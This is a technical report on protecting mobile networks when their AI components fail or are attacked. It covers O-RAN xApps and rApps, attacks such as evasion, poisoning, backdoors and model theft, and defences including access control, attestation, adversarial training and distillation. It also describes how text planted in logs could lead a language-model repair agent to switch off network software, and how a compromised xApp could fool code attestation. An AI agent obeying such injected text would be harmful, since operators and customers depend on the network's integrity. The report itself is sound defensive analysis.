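# Protecting communication networks when their AI components fail or are attacked

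## What AI does in communication networks and how it can fail

A communication network carries calls, messages and data between phones, computers and online services. Network operators now use machine learning to make many routine decisions, such as which radio settings suit a phone, which cells can be put into sleep mode at night, which web requests come from an attacker and what caused a fault. In this report, an AI component is any part of a network whose output comes from a trained model, from a small classifier to a language-model agent that rewrites configuration files. Protecting the network means maintaining service and limiting damage when such a component breaks, receives false data or comes under an attacker's control.

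### From the phone to the core network

When someone opens a web page on a phone, the phone sends a radio signal to a nearby base station. The base station turns the signal into data and passes it, usually over fibre, to the operator's core network. The core checks the subscription, tracks which cell the phone is in, and forwards the data to the internet. The base stations and their software make up the radio access network (RAN). Conditions change fastest in the RAN, because the quality of a radio link shifts whenever the phone moves or a bus drives past.

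For a long time, one vendor sold the whole base station as a closed box. Open RAN (O-RAN) combines parts from different vendors through open interfaces specified by an industry body, the O-RAN ALLIANCE. *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps* (Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) describes a radio unit, a distributed unit and a central unit that together do the work of the old box, plus two platforms for control software, the RAN Intelligent Controllers (RICs). The near-real-time RIC hosts applications called xApps. It reads measurements from the base stations and sends commands back over the E2 link, in a loop that takes between 10 milliseconds and 1 second. The non-real-time RIC hosts applications called rApps, which handle anything slower than a second and send policy guidance to the near-real-time RIC.

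The measurements a network reports about itself (throughput, packet loss, signal strength, the share of radio capacity in use) are called telemetry. Telemetry stayed with the vendor in the closed box, but in O-RAN a third party's program can read it and, if given the wrong permissions, write it too. This is why so much of the security research on AI in mobile networks concerns xApps and rApps.

### Where the AI sits

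AI components turn up at nearly every point along this path, and the time they have to decide varies enormously.

| AI component | Where it runs | What it decides | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scheduler | Inside the base station | Radio settings and shares of capacity for each phone | About a millisecond |
| xApp | Near-real-time RIC | For example, whether there is interference | 10 milliseconds to 1 second |
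| rApp | Non-real-time RIC | For example, which cells to switch off | Over a second, often minutes or hours |
| NWDAF | Core network | Which phones behave abnormally, where load will rise | No fixed deadline; seconds or longer |
| Traffic or bot filter | Network edge, or in front of a website | Whether to pass, challenge or block | Milliseconds |
| Language-model agent | Operations centre | The likely cause of a fault, and the repair | Seconds to minutes, longer if a person must approve |

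rApps are well ahead of the other kind of RIC application in adoption. The analyst blog post *Non-RT RIC, AI-RAN, and the AI Grid* (2026) reports that AT&T, TELUS and Swisscom have made production decisions on rApp platforms, and that AT&T is replacing two older automation systems with one. Some of this automation already runs unattended. In *How rApps are accelerating the journey to autonomous RAN operations* (van der Lande, Nichiforov and Lam, 2026), an engineering lead at a North American operator says that when a site goes down, the software tilts the neighbouring antennas to fill the gap and "we just let it run". That operator is probably not typical, since 58% of the 50 large operators surveyed for the same report placed themselves at Level 2 (partial autonomy) on a five-level scale. Ericsson, which sells rApps, paid for the survey.

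xApps are another matter. In 2024 RCR Wireless News (2024) carried a forecast that rApps would spread long before xApps did, and the contracts of 2026 fit it. xApps also depend on base stations that support the O-RAN interfaces. In a vendor-sponsored poll by Brown (2026), in *Open RAN Operator Survey*, 13% of respondents at mobile operators reported that their company was actively deploying O-RAN architecture in its production network. GSMA Intelligence's *Open RAN as 2026 looms* puts 22% of operators in the initial phases of open RAN, against 21% for open networking technologies in general six years earlier. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *Multiple operators are “getting their hands dirty” deploying O-RAN-based networks!* (2026) reports large rollouts under way, at a pace slower than many had expected. So most of what anyone knows about attacks on xApps comes from testbeds, and the number of live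 xApps that an attacker could reach today is probably small.

AI inside the radio link doesn't need a RIC, because the vendor ships it as part of its base station software. Ericsson (2026) has moved a neural-network scheduler into large-scale trials on T-Mobile's live US network, where it predicts radio conditions and picks settings to match. According to Fierce Network's *T-Mobile fetes AI RAN innovation with Ericsson*, the two companies measured nearly 10% better use of spectrum and up to 15% faster downloads, and aimed for commercial use in the third quarter of 2026. Tomás (2026) reported in *Ericsson says telco-grade AI RAN must deliver measurable gains at scale* that about 15 Ericsson customers had AI of this general kind in live deployments or trials by September. A month later, AT&T and Verizon were also reporting gains, according to Tomás (2026) in *AI in the RAN moves toward the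 scale test*. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Evolution of O-RAN Near-RT RIC toward 6G* that AI for the air interface also entered the binding part of the mobile standards with Release 19.

The standard component for analytics in the core network is the Network Data Analytics Function (NWDAF). According to *Security aspects of using AI/ML techniques in telecom sector* (2025), a technical report from the European telecom standards body ETSI, the NWDAF gathers events from the other core functions. It flags a phone as possibly hijacked or misused if the phone appears in an unexpected place, bounces between neighbouring cells, sends an unusually long or heavy stream of data, or seems to take part in a flooding attack. A management system can then use those findings to predict faults and suggest causes. Although the NWDAF is part of the standard, an operator may not have switched it on,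 and ETSI does not report how many have.

Filters are the most ordinary item in the table. A traffic filter sorts flows into normal and hostile. A bot filter scores each web request by how likely it is to come from a program instead of a person, and the website then lets the request through, asks for proof that the sender is a person, or refuses it. Large hosting and content delivery companies sell bot filtering as a standard product, so this AI component is past the trial stage and acts directly on live traffic.

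The newest AI components in communication networks are language-model agents. ETSI describes how one could repair a network. After another component identifies a fault, the language model drafts a course of action, which may include steps for a technician, configuration changes and code patches. If the draft contains only configuration and code, an orchestration system can apply it without human involvement. In February 2025 Deutsche Telekom introduced RAN Guardian, which uses Google's Gemini model, as an agent that detects problems in the radio network and carries out corrections. Geelen, writing on the company's website, reports that it is now live, but describes its work only as monitoring and helping with troubleshooting. The company is extending it to its other European networks, beginning with the Czech Republic and Croatia, and a successor called MINDR extends the approach to the transport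 and core networks, according to TelecomTV's *DT, Google Cloud expand agentic AI collaboration with MINDR*. Deutsche Telekom wants more autonomy over time but keeps human approval for critical changes, as Tomás (2026) reported in October in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation*. Most operators are at an earlier stage. In Brown's survey, 10% of respondents had trials or pilots of agents in the RAN, and 48% were evaluating them.

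### An xApp that classifies interference

The example throughout is a small AI component, an xApp that Gajjar and colleagues ran on an LTE and 5G testbed with real radio signals. Its only task is to detect jamming of the uplink, the direction from phone to base station. They tried two versions. One takes a spectrogram, a picture of signal strength at each frequency over time, and classifies it with the type of neural network used to classify photographs. The other uses ordinary performance figures from the base station. Both versions output either "interference" or "no interference".

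The base station uses the xApp's output to choose how it sets modulation and coding. Modulation sets how many bits each radio symbol carries, and coding sets how many spare bits are added so the receiver can repair errors. Without interference, packing more bits into each symbol gets more data through. Near a jammer, tightly packed data arrives with blocks corrupted and the phone has to send them again, so using fewer bits per symbol and more spare bits gets more through. When the xApp detects interference, the testbed's base station adapts both settings to the conditions. If the xApp misses it, the base station stays on fixed settings, so errors rise and throughput falls.

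(Commercial base stations adapt their modulation and coding all the time without waiting for an xApp. The testbed therefore gives this one decision more weight than it would have in the field, which suits an example but is worth remembering when damage figures come up.)

### Failure by accident

The interference xApp can fail in many ways without being attacked. Its model was trained on recordings of particular jammers, and a new source of interference, or a new building that reflects the signal, can produce spectrograms unlike any of them. The classifier will still output one of its two labels. Its input data can also be wrong or missing. A software update on the base station might change the unit of a measurement, or a dropped connection might leave a column of zeros that looks like a quiet channel.

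An xApp can also simply crash and stop responding. In a related failure, the program keeps running but cannot reach its model. This matters little for a classifier on the RIC itself, but a good deal for an agent like RAN Guardian, whose language model comes from Google's cloud platform.

A crash is easier to handle than wrong answers, because the answers stop and a simple timer can detect that. A timer can't catch wrong answers that arrive on time and in the right format. The version of the xApp that reads performance figures was correct on 97.9% of samples with no attack under way, so about one answer in fifty was wrong even when everything was working normally. At one decision a second, that would be about 1,800 mistakes a day, so the base station has to use the answers in a way that tolerates mistakes.

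### Failure under attack

Accidental failures occur more or less at random, but an attacker chooses which cell to target and when, and can try again if an attempt fails. A good record under ordinary conditions is therefore weak evidence of safety.

Evasion means altering a model's input while the model is in use so that its output is wrong. Let x be the input (here, the numbers that make up a spectrogram), f(x) the model's answer, and d the change that the attacker adds. The attack succeeds when

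f(x + d) ≠ f(x), with ‖d‖ ≤ e.

Here ‖d‖ is the size of the change, for instance the largest change to any single number, and e is the limit on it. The definition needs a limit because anyone can change the answer by replacing the whole input, and because large changes are easier to notice. Random noise within the same limit seldom changes the answer, so the attacker searches for a d that does.

In the example, f(x) is "interference" and f(x + d) is "no interference", so the jammer goes unreported. The attacker needs a way to change the input. Another application on the same RIC could do this if it has permission to write to the shared data store (telemetry tampering), and so could a transmitter within range of the antenna. When a model has only two possible outputs, the attacker just needs the wrong one. When it has more, the attacker can aim for a particular output y, and the condition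 becomes f(x + d) = y. Gajjar and colleagues also attacked an rApp that saves power by choosing among six ways of switching a site's two extra cells on or off. The most harmful output in that case is to switch both cells off at the busiest hour.

Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker tampers with the data the model learns from. (Gajjar and colleagues sometimes also use the word for tampering while the model is in use.) If enough recordings of a particular jammer are labeled "no interference", the model learns to ignore that jammer. The attacker needs access to the training data or to whoever collects it, but not to the live network.

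A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. The interference xApp might work perfectly until a faint tone appears at one frequency, and then report no interference regardless of the actual conditions. To plant a backdoor, an attacker must be able to tamper with the model during training or delivery, for example at the vendor. Ordinary acceptance tests are unlikely to find it because they do not contain the trigger. ETSI describes a similar case for load balancing, in which a trigger makes the model overload particular cells.

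In model theft, an attacker trains a copy of a model using only its observed inputs and outputs. For the interference xApp, the direct loss is modest and falls on the vendor. The greater danger is that the attacker can use the copy to work out an evasion, without touching the original model until the actual attack.

Prompt injection works on language models because they receive both instructions and data as text. It doesn't affect the interference xApp, which takes numbers as input. But suppose a language-model agent reads the xApp's logs to find out why throughput has dropped. An attacker who can insert text into those logs may be able to make the agent switch off the xApp. ETSI warns of injection through logs, and rates models that read customers' trouble tickets as high risk because any customer can submit a ticket.

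ETSI sorts attacks with categories from NIST, the US standards institute: AI supply chain, evasion, poisoning, privacy and prompt injection. Corrupted training data counts as both poisoning and a supply chain attack, and backdoors have no category of their own. ETSI also lists four attacker goals. Hiding a jammer from the xApp is an "integrity violation", and degrading the model until it is useless is an "availability breakdown". Model theft is a "privacy compromise", which covers discovering a model's characteristics as well as its training data. An "abuse violation" is using a deployed model for the attacker's purposes, such as making a repair agent damage the network. These lists cover only attacks, so an operator needs a separate one for accidents.

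### Conventional controls, and four views on defence

Networks had defences long before they used AI models. Authentication checks the identity of a person, device or program before granting access. Encryption scrambles data so that only holders of the right key can read it. Integrity protection lets a receiver detect whether anyone has altered data or software along the way. Isolation keeps programs apart so that a fault or break-in affecting one does not spread to the rest. Least privilege gives each user or program only the access its task requires.

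Least privilege would stop a neighbouring application from rewriting the interference xApp's spectrograms. None of the five does much about a hostile transmitter, whose signal comes in through the antenna like everyone else's. Cases of that sort are where opinions part, and although most real designs combine several defences, engineers differ on which one should hold when the others fail:

- An AI component is software like any other, and conventional controls are the main thing that protects it.
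- Some bad input will always get through, so the models themselves must be able to withstand it.
- Any model can fail, so the network must be able to run without its AI, on fixed rules or older algorithms.
- AI agents can do harm faster than anyone can undo it, so people should approve what they change before the change reaches the live network.

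## The view that AI should be secured like any other network software

Most of the attacks described so far require access to the telemetry, the training data or the model itself. Supporters of conventional security argue that, apart from signals that come in through the antenna, attacks on a model have to pass through data, code or a platform that somebody owns, and network engineers already know how to control access to those.

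Access controls also work even when no one has predicted the attack. A model hardened against one kind of altered input may still fail on another, but an application without permission to write to the shared data store can't alter the interference xApp's input there, even if the attacker's method is new.

The flaws that people have found in O-RAN software so far look fairly ordinary, too. Villa, Guerra and colleagues (2026), in *A Queryable Graph-Based Security Analysis Framework for O-RAN*, combined specifications, research papers, open-source projects and public vulnerability records in one database. Of the 21 weaknesses they linked to recorded vulnerabilities, 11 were memory-safety errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Research papers accounted for 20 of the vulnerabilities, and 18 of those came from fuzzing, which means feeding a program masses of malformed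 input to see what breaks. None of this is specific to machine learning, and an attacker who can take over the whole RIC has no need to fool the models on it. (The count does lean towards this view. Public vulnerability databases exist to record software bugs, and a classifier that is merely easy to fool would seldom get an entry.)

### How an xApp gets onto the network

The O-RAN ALLIANCE's security group writes the security rules for O-RAN. ETSI republished them in June 2025 as *O-RAN Security Requirements and Controls Specifications*, and the group has since tightened some of them. Suppose a small software company sells the interference xApp to an operator.

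The company first tests the package for vulnerabilities and then signs it. To sign it, the company computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one bit of the package, and locks the hash with a private key that only the company holds. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Under the O-RAN ALLIANCE's 2026 list of mandatory requirements, the company must also supply a signed software bill of materials, which is an inventory of the xApp's components. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used library, the operator can look up which of its xApps contain that library.

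When the package arrives, the operator's management system, Service Management and Orchestration (SMO), computes the hash again and compares it with the signed one. It also checks the vendor's certificate against a root certificate that the operator received earlier through a separate trusted channel, so an attacker can't pass the check by forging both the package and the certificate. The operator scans the package for known vulnerabilities, and the vendor has to fix any that are found. The operator then adds its own signature, which ties the package to that operator. The platform starts the xApp only if the package has both signatures.

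At this point the xApp still has no identity on the RIC. Under the procedure that ETSI sets out, it gets one as follows:

1. The management system gives the xApp the RIC's address, a root certificate and a starter credential.
2. The xApp opens an encrypted connection to the RIC, generates its own pair of keys and asks for a certificate.
3. The RIC checks the credential, checks that the xApp really holds the private key, and assigns it a random ID.
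4. The operator's certificate authority issues a certificate with that ID inside it.

With this certificate, the xApp and the RIC platform can use mutual TLS, a form of the protocol that protects web pages. On the web, usually only the server has to prove its identity, but mutual TLS requires both sides to do so.

Once the RIC has verified a program's identity, it uses OAuth 2.0 to control what the program may do. Under this standard, the program presents a token that carries its permissions. The interference xApp needs to read measurements from its own cells and report whether it found interference, but it doesn't need to change those measurements or send commands to base stations elsewhere. The operator can hide some of the RIC's services from the xApp, limit it to certain base stations, and allow control commands only within a set scope. The xApp must also register and obtain authorisation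 before using the shared data store.

Operators can define such permissions by role ("monitoring xApps may read") or by attribute, based on properties of the requester, the data and the circumstances. ETSI recommends role-based access for the cloud platform underneath the RIC and requires attribute-based access for the central log store. For the shared data store, the RIC has to authenticate each xApp and check its authorisation, but the operator sets the policy. In the 2025 text, limiting each xApp to the permissions it needs was a guideline, so an operator could have let every xApp write everywhere and arguably still complied. That would have removed the main protection against a hostile xApp on the same RIC. The group strengthened its least-privilege requirements during 2025, and its 2026 list makes least-privilege authorisation mandatory for programming interfaces.

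Once the xApp is running, the RIC checks that values arriving over E2 fall within preset ranges and that messages don't arrive too fast, and it logs any failure. A range check could catch a software update that changed a measurement's unit, but it would miss an evasion attack that shifts many numbers slightly while keeping them all in range. The network also keeps a separate security log for each xApp in tamper-proof storage, so that investigators can work out afterwards which program did what. The 2026 list adds alarms for abnormal use of computing resources and counters that help spot attacks on authentication. When the operator retires the xApp, it revokes the certificate, the tokens and the ID.

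All of these checks concern where the xApp came from and what it may touch, so a vendor's own properly signed backdoor would pass them. (The 2026 list also has a category of AI-specific requirements, such as adversarial training, which go beyond this view.)

### Protection on the links, and what it costs

An attacker who can't get onto the RIC might attack the links into it. The protection differs from link to link, as the O-RAN ALLIANCE's 2026 summary shows.

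| Interface | What it connects | Encryption and integrity | Control of permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | The two RICs | TLS | OAuth 2.0 |
| R1 | rApps and the non-real-time RIC | TLS | OAuth 2.0 |
| Y1 | Near-real-time RIC and outside users of its analytics | TLS | OAuth 2.0 |
| O1 | Management system and network elements | TLS | NACM, a set of access rules for configuration data |
| O2 | Management system and cloud platform | TLS | OAuth 2.0 |
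| E2 | Near-real-time RIC and base stations | IPsec | None listed |
| Open fronthaul, management | Radio unit and distributed unit | TLS or SSH | NACM, 802.1X |
| Open fronthaul, control and timing | Radio unit and distributed unit | MACsec, optional | 802.1X |
| Open fronthaul, user data | Radio unit and distributed unit | PDCP; MACsec optional | 802.1X |

E2 uses IPsec, which encrypts and authenticates individual packets, because TLS does not support its time-critical traffic. The blank in the E2 row means that the platform inside the RIC decides which xApp may send a command. If an attacker controls that platform, the link provides no further check on the commands sent to the base station.

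The weakest protection is on the fronthaul, the link between the antenna site's radio unit and the distributed unit. It carries the raw signal samples from which software can compute a spectrogram, so someone who altered them could in principle hide a jammer without attacking the RIC. PDCP encrypts the contents of calls and data but does not authenticate those samples. MACsec, which encrypts traffic between neighbouring Ethernet ports, would protect them, but it is optional. In the June 2025 rules, 802.1X, which keeps a port closed until the device at the other end authenticates itself, was optional too, though the group intended to make it mandatory.

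Requiring equipment to support encryption doesn't ensure that operators switch it on. *Evaluation of Security-Induced Latency on 5G RAN Interfaces and User Plane Communication* (Michaelides, Lapawa and colleagues, 2026) reports an unnamed 5G equipment maker's account of what operators do. The company said that operators of traditional 5G networks typically leave the optional security controls off because of bandwidth and possible bottlenecks. It said that they almost always turn the controls on when the base station is split across different sites, because one fence can't enclose all the parts. This is only one company's account, but it suggests that operators would usually turn the controls on in O-RAN, which splits the base station by design.

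Performance is a poor reason to leave E2 unencrypted. Groen, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Implementing and Evaluating Security in O-RAN*, added IPsec to an E2 link and measured at most 50 microseconds of extra processing delay at any packet size they tried. Perera, Mackay and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantum-Safe O-RAN*, found a larger effect between two virtual machines, where average latency rose from 125 to 290 microseconds. That increase is still less than 2% of a 10-millisecond control loop, the fastest that the near-real-time RIC runs.

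Encryption also makes packets bigger, by at least 57 bytes each in the tests by Groen and colleagues. One small acknowledgement grew from 62 bytes to 138. The extra bytes mattered little at the volumes tested. With ten phones, E2 carried an average of 3.5 megabits per second, while the slowest cipher could handle 505 and the fastest 1,370. The processor limited throughput, so a busy site may need more computing power or dedicated encryption hardware.

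Perera and colleagues also tried a key exchange designed to withstand future quantum computers. It added about 3 to 5 milliseconds to IPsec tunnel setup, which happens rarely. The xApp they ran, a simple monitoring program, stayed stable.

The delay matters more for user data that has to travel from the phone to the core network and back within a millisecond, the target for the most delay-sensitive 5G services. Michaelides and colleagues measured a delay of only about 60 microseconds each way for IPsec on one internal link of the base station, but with security switched on along the whole path, the cryptography alone pushed the round trip past a millisecond. A factory that wants such a service therefore faces a trade-off between speed and security that a RIC doesn't.

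### What zero trust adds

Zero trust requires separate approval for each request, even from software already inside the network. Older network designs tended to trust anything inside, so two xApps that had passed the same onboarding checks and ran on the same RIC could trust each other. A zero-trust design assumes that either xApp may be hostile, or may have become hostile since it was checked. NIST set out the principles in 2020, and the O-RAN ALLIANCE has committed to following them. They include deciding access for each session, granting the least privilege that the task allows, and monitoring every resource.

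In 2025 the security group added preset expiry times to authorisation decisions, so the interference xApp's permissions no longer last indefinitely and a stolen token eventually stops working. The group also strengthened the requirements that protect data, models and application packages.

Katsis, Karim and Bertino (2025), in *Zero-Trust Strategies for O-RAN Cellular Networks*, want to go further than the existing protections, which they regard as a sound baseline that secures components one by one, without a model of trust that changes as the threat changes. In their design, access would also depend on the current "health" of the phone or xApp requesting it. They see gaps in how operators buy and onboard outside components, and in how precisely the rules define what each component may do. They fault an earlier survey for leaving out reproducible builds, benchmark datasets and training metadata,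 which would help a buyer check a model whose workings nobody can read line by line. A buyer who asks for these is examining the model as well as the software around it, so this form of zero trust overlaps with the view that models themselves need attention. They also warn that operators can't just copy zero trust from office networks, because the checks have to keep up with the radio network.

The security group is open about how much remains. It measures itself against a maturity model from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and is working towards "Initial", the second of four stages. In its 2026 summary the O-RAN ALLIANCE lists the areas that still need specifications:

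- backups;
- rules for dividing the network into segments, and monitoring of those segments;
- supply chain protections;
- the data that operators need to keep an inventory of their equipment;
- protection for the software layer that gives applications access to hardware accelerators.

The supply chain gap is probably the most serious one for AI components, since a backdoor would enter through the supply chain. The group was also still refining the details of certificate handling in 2026. One vendor handles all the certificates in a closed base station, but an O-RAN operator has to make certificates from several vendors work together.

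Continuous monitoring, which zero trust depends on, is also at an early stage. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *60 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2025* describes the recommendations in the group's 2025 monitoring study as only "a place holder" for later requirements, and monitoring was still on the list of active work in 2026. Testing has moved faster. The O-RAN ALLIANCE's *59 New or Updated O-RAN Technical Documents Released since March 2026* includes security test cases for radio units, with equivalents planned for the distributed unit and the management system. Both need these tests, because Villa and colleagues found that the specifications list dozens of threats to the distributed unit, the management system and the cloud platform, but that the research they collected had tested few if any of them in practice.

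### Checks while the xApp is running

Signatures and certificates verify that an xApp had not been tampered with when it started. An attacker can still change it afterwards, or send false data through a base station with valid credentials. In *Towards a Multi-Layer Defence Framework*, Alimohammadi, Mayhoub and colleagues (2025) built defences against attacks after startup. They assume that the RIC platform itself can be trusted, and add separate checks for incoming E2 messages, the telemetry inside those messages, and the xApps' code.

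Their test bed had two servers. One ran FlexRIC, an open-source near-real-time RIC, and the other ran a commercial emulator of the base stations and phones. The tests used no radio signals. They repeated each scenario ten times.

A filter at the point where E2 enters the RIC searches every incoming message for the patterns of 100 known attacks before the RIC decodes it. If the filter finds a match, the RIC can drop the message, block the base station that sent it, alert an administrator, or do several of these. In a network of four E2 nodes, two of them malicious, the filter caught every attack, as expected, because the emulator injected patterns that the filter already knew. Alimohammadi and colleagues point out that an attacker who rewrites the pattern can get past the filter. The filter is fast. Checking a routine measurement report took 0.13 milliseconds on average and 0.68 at worst.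 The long message that a base station sends when it first connects took up to 67 milliseconds, but that happens outside the control loop.

The detector that checks telemetry for tampering, or "poisoning", is itself an AI component. It is an LSTM, a type of neural network for sequential data, and it uses ten consecutive records from a phone to check whether the latest figures fit. The records hold throughput, radio capacity used and packet counts, each for uplink and downlink. The detector passes clean records to a database, where other xApps read them.

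The test network had three base stations and 50 phones. To simulate an attacker on the E2 link, Alimohammadi and colleagues inflated the measurements of selected phones by factors from 1.2 to 1.5. The LSTM caught between 98.0% and 99.4% of the tampered records and wrongly flagged 0.01% to 0.02% of the genuine ones. Three other types of neural network detected tampering about as well, and the fastest took a third as long as the LSTM.

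Fifty phones that each report once a second produce 4.32 million records a day, so even with a false alarm rate of 0.01%, the detector would wrongly flag about 430 of them. Dropping those records would do little harm, but blocking a base station each time would be a disaster. The detection rates also apply only to a narrow kind of attack. The detector was tested on the same kind of inflation it was trained on, and Alimohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that it could miss slow, stealthy changes. They did not test the small, carefully calculated changes that evasion attacks use.

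IPsec already stops outsiders from altering E2 traffic, so the detector is most useful when the attacker controls a base station. It doesn't help when a neighbouring xApp rewrites records already in the database, so access control is still needed to prevent that.

**Attestation of running code.** Attestation means making a program demonstrate that nobody has changed it. Before deployment, the RIC stores a trusted copy M₀ of the xApp's program memory. While the xApp is running, the RIC sends it a random number s, and the xApp returns a hash H computed from s and its current memory M. The RIC then checks whether

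H(s, M) = H(s, M₀).

A mismatch means the code has changed, and the RIC can revoke the xApp's control privileges or block it. A tampered xApp can't replay an old answer because s is new every time.

In the tests, the RIC repeated this check every five seconds and detected every injection of foreign code. After a slower first round, the check took about 0.67 milliseconds per megabyte, or roughly 6 milliseconds for the 8.5-megabyte xApp, and it ran outside the control loop. However, the code that computes the answer sits inside the xApp, so an attacker who controls the xApp could defeat the check by keeping a clean copy in memory, computing the hash from that, and running something else. Special security hardware would make this harder, but Alimohammadi and colleagues left it out because operators can't count on having it in every cloud. Attestation also compares the xApp only with the version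 that the operator accepted, so a model that was faulty on arrival still passes.

The researchers measured the combined delay from the defences by running an xApp that looks for floods of handovers, with and without the protection. With 50 phones, the protection delayed the xApp's data by 7.3 milliseconds on average and 8.1 at most. With 500 phones, the average delay was 76.7 milliseconds and the maximum was 79.5. Nearly all of the delay came from the telemetry detector, and attestation had no meaningful effect.

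Alimohammadi and colleagues' xApp made one decision a second, which left plenty of time for the detector to run. On a 10-millisecond loop, the detector would use most of the available time with 50 phones and exceed it with 500. If the delay keeps growing in proportion, it would reach about 150 milliseconds with 1,000 phones. The researchers suggest lighter models or faster hardware for large networks. They also suggest letting the most time-sensitive xApps skip the detector and read the raw measurements, but this would leave the fastest decisions without its protection.

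## The view that models themselves must be made robust

An xApp that skips the telemetry detector to save time must rely on its own model to handle misleading measurements. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, which studies attacks on models and defenses against them, argue that every AI component should be prepared to handle such measurements on its own. A model can give the wrong answer even when its data is properly signed and encrypted, for instance because a hostile transmitter distorted the signal at the antenna.

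In *Unmasking Vulnerabilities*, Ergu, Nguyen and colleagues attacked a program that had learned to divide radio capacity among phones. They altered the signal conditions that the program observed, which jammers or a group of hijacked phones could do over the air. Data rates fell by up to 40% and packet delivery by up to 78%. Services that need very short delays were affected most.

Researchers at Intel Labs make a similar point about hardware in *Enhancing O-RAN Security* (2024). Confidential computing keeps a program and its data in a protected area of the processor. This can hide a model from an attacker and prevent tampering with its inputs inside the computer, but it can't stop someone from transmitting radio noise while phones measure signal strength.

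Supporters also doubt that access controls will always keep attackers out. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (Dayaratne, Pham and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a malicious xApp can write to the shared data store, because earlier research found no robust authentication or authorisation for the store.

But a robust model only withstands changes up to a certain size. This is a reasonable limit for a hostile transmitter, since distance and power restrict what it can do to a signal. An xApp with write access has no such restriction. It could replace the current record with one from a moment without interference, and the model would then be correct to report "no interference" for the input it receives. Only access control or a comparison with other measurements would help. Many of the experiments on O-RAN defences use this kind of attacker but assume that it keeps its changes small.

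### Training on altered inputs

Adversarial training prepares a model for evasion by showing it altered inputs together with the right answers. Ordinary training adjusts the model's weights w, the numbers that determine its answers, to reduce the loss L, a measure of how wrong the answers are. Adversarial training reduces the loss under the worst change that fits within the limit:

min over w of the average of [ max over ‖d‖ ≤ e of L(f(x + d), c) ]

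The average runs over the training examples. As before, x is the input, f the model, d the change and e the limit on its size, while c is the correct label. For the interference xApp, the training program would repeat these steps:

1. Take a batch of recordings with their correct labels.
2. For each recording, search within the limit for the change that raises the loss most.
3. Adjust the weights so that the model does better on the altered recordings.
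4. Move on to the next batch and search again, because the worst change depends on the new weights.

A much simpler model shows the effect. Suppose a classifier multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and reports interference if the total is above zero. An attacker who can move each number by at most e can lower the total by at most

e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Suppose a detector adds up weighted measurements of a radio signal and reports a jammer when the total score is above zero. An attacker who can change each measurement by up to a fixed limit can lower the score by at most that limit multiplied by the sum of the weights' absolute values. If a jammer's recording scores higher than this maximum reduction, no change within the limit can hide the jammer. Adversarial training therefore reduces any weight that adds more to the maximum reduction than it contributes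 to recognising jammers.

The formula also suggests why large inputs are hard to protect. The interference xApp's spectrogram has 128 × 128 = 16,384 numbers, while the version that reads performance figures takes only 60. With an average weight of 0.01 and e = 0.1, an attacker could shift the total by 16.4 for the spectrogram but only 0.06 for the performance figures. (A model with more inputs tends to have smaller weights, so the real gap is narrower.)

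A neural network has no such simple formula. The search in step 2 finds a bad change but not necessarily the worst one, so a more thorough attacker may still find a harmful change that the training missed. The engineers also have to choose e in advance, and the training offers no assurance against changes larger than e.

Making a model robust is harder when each of its decisions affects its later inputs. Reinforcement learning trains such a model, called a policy, by rewarding it for good results. The Intel researchers worked on an xApp that decides which cell each phone connects to. They altered the measurements so that the policy made mistakes, then trained it further on examples from the network states that resulted. They also tried regularised training, which penalises a policy if small changes to its input alter its output. In simulation, the defences improved coverage by about 15% compared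 with no defence. The researchers reran their attacks on the retrained policies, which is a fairer test than reusing changes made for the old ones, but they didn't try a new method of attack.

Resource allocation needs the same kind of protection. After their 2024 attack, Ergu and Nguyen proposed RADAR, a defence designed to make allocation policies trained by reinforcement learning withstand false observations. A convincing test of any such defence must let the attacker recalculate the false observations for the defended policy and keep sending them over many decisions, because a policy that recovers from one false observation may still fail after a long series of them.

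### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation makes no use of altered inputs. It trains a first model, the "teacher", and then trains a second, the "student", on the teacher's outputs. These outputs are probabilities, which a classifier computes from its raw scores z with a function called softmax:

Pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The number T is called the temperature. It is normally 1, and a higher value moves the probabilities closer together. Suppose the teacher scores two recordings, one of a strong jammer and one of a faint jammer. The strong jammer's scores are 8 for "interference" and 0 for "no interference", and the faint jammer's are 2 and 0.

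| Temperature | Probability of interference, strong jammer | Probability of interference, faint jammer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.97% | 88.1% |
| 5 | 83.2% | 59.9% |
| 20 | 59.9% | 52.5% |

The ordinary label for both recordings is "interference." The softened outputs also show that the classification was less certain for the faint jammer. A student that learns from them should, in theory, change its answer more gradually as the input changes, which leaves an attacker fewer abrupt jumps to exploit.

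In *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this on an interference xApp with the same design as the example. They trained the teacher at a high temperature and used a temperature of 1 for the student, which had the same structure. The student's training objective gave 90% of the weight to matching the teacher's probabilities and 10% to matching the correct labels. Since the student was no larger than the original model, it should take no longer to make a decision.

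The attacker was a malicious xApp on the same RIC. It could write to the shared database and had complete knowledge of the original model. These are the accuracies with e = 0.1:

| Version of the xApp | No attack | Attack, no defence | Attack, distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram | 98% | 0% | 96% |
| Performance figures | 97.9% | 3.7% | 98.3% |

Chiejina and colleagues then ran phone traffic over the air for three minutes and switched on a jammer halfway through. With the distilled models, throughput and error rates were close to those without an attack. All of the jamming was strong, though, and they acknowledge that weaker interference needs more work.

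In the same tests, adversarial training helped little on spectrograms and moderately on performance figures. The comparison wasn't quite fair, because the researchers trained that model on changes with e = 0.02 and then tested it on changes up to five times larger.

A bigger problem is that Chiejina and colleagues do not describe recalculating the attack for the distilled model. If the attacker reused changes computed for the original model, the test shows only that those changes don't transfer well to a different model. Such reuse would also explain why the distilled model scored slightly higher under attack than the original did when it wasn't attacked. Gajjar and colleagues later got past both distillation and adversarial training without access to the model's internals.

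### Defences that come with a guarantee

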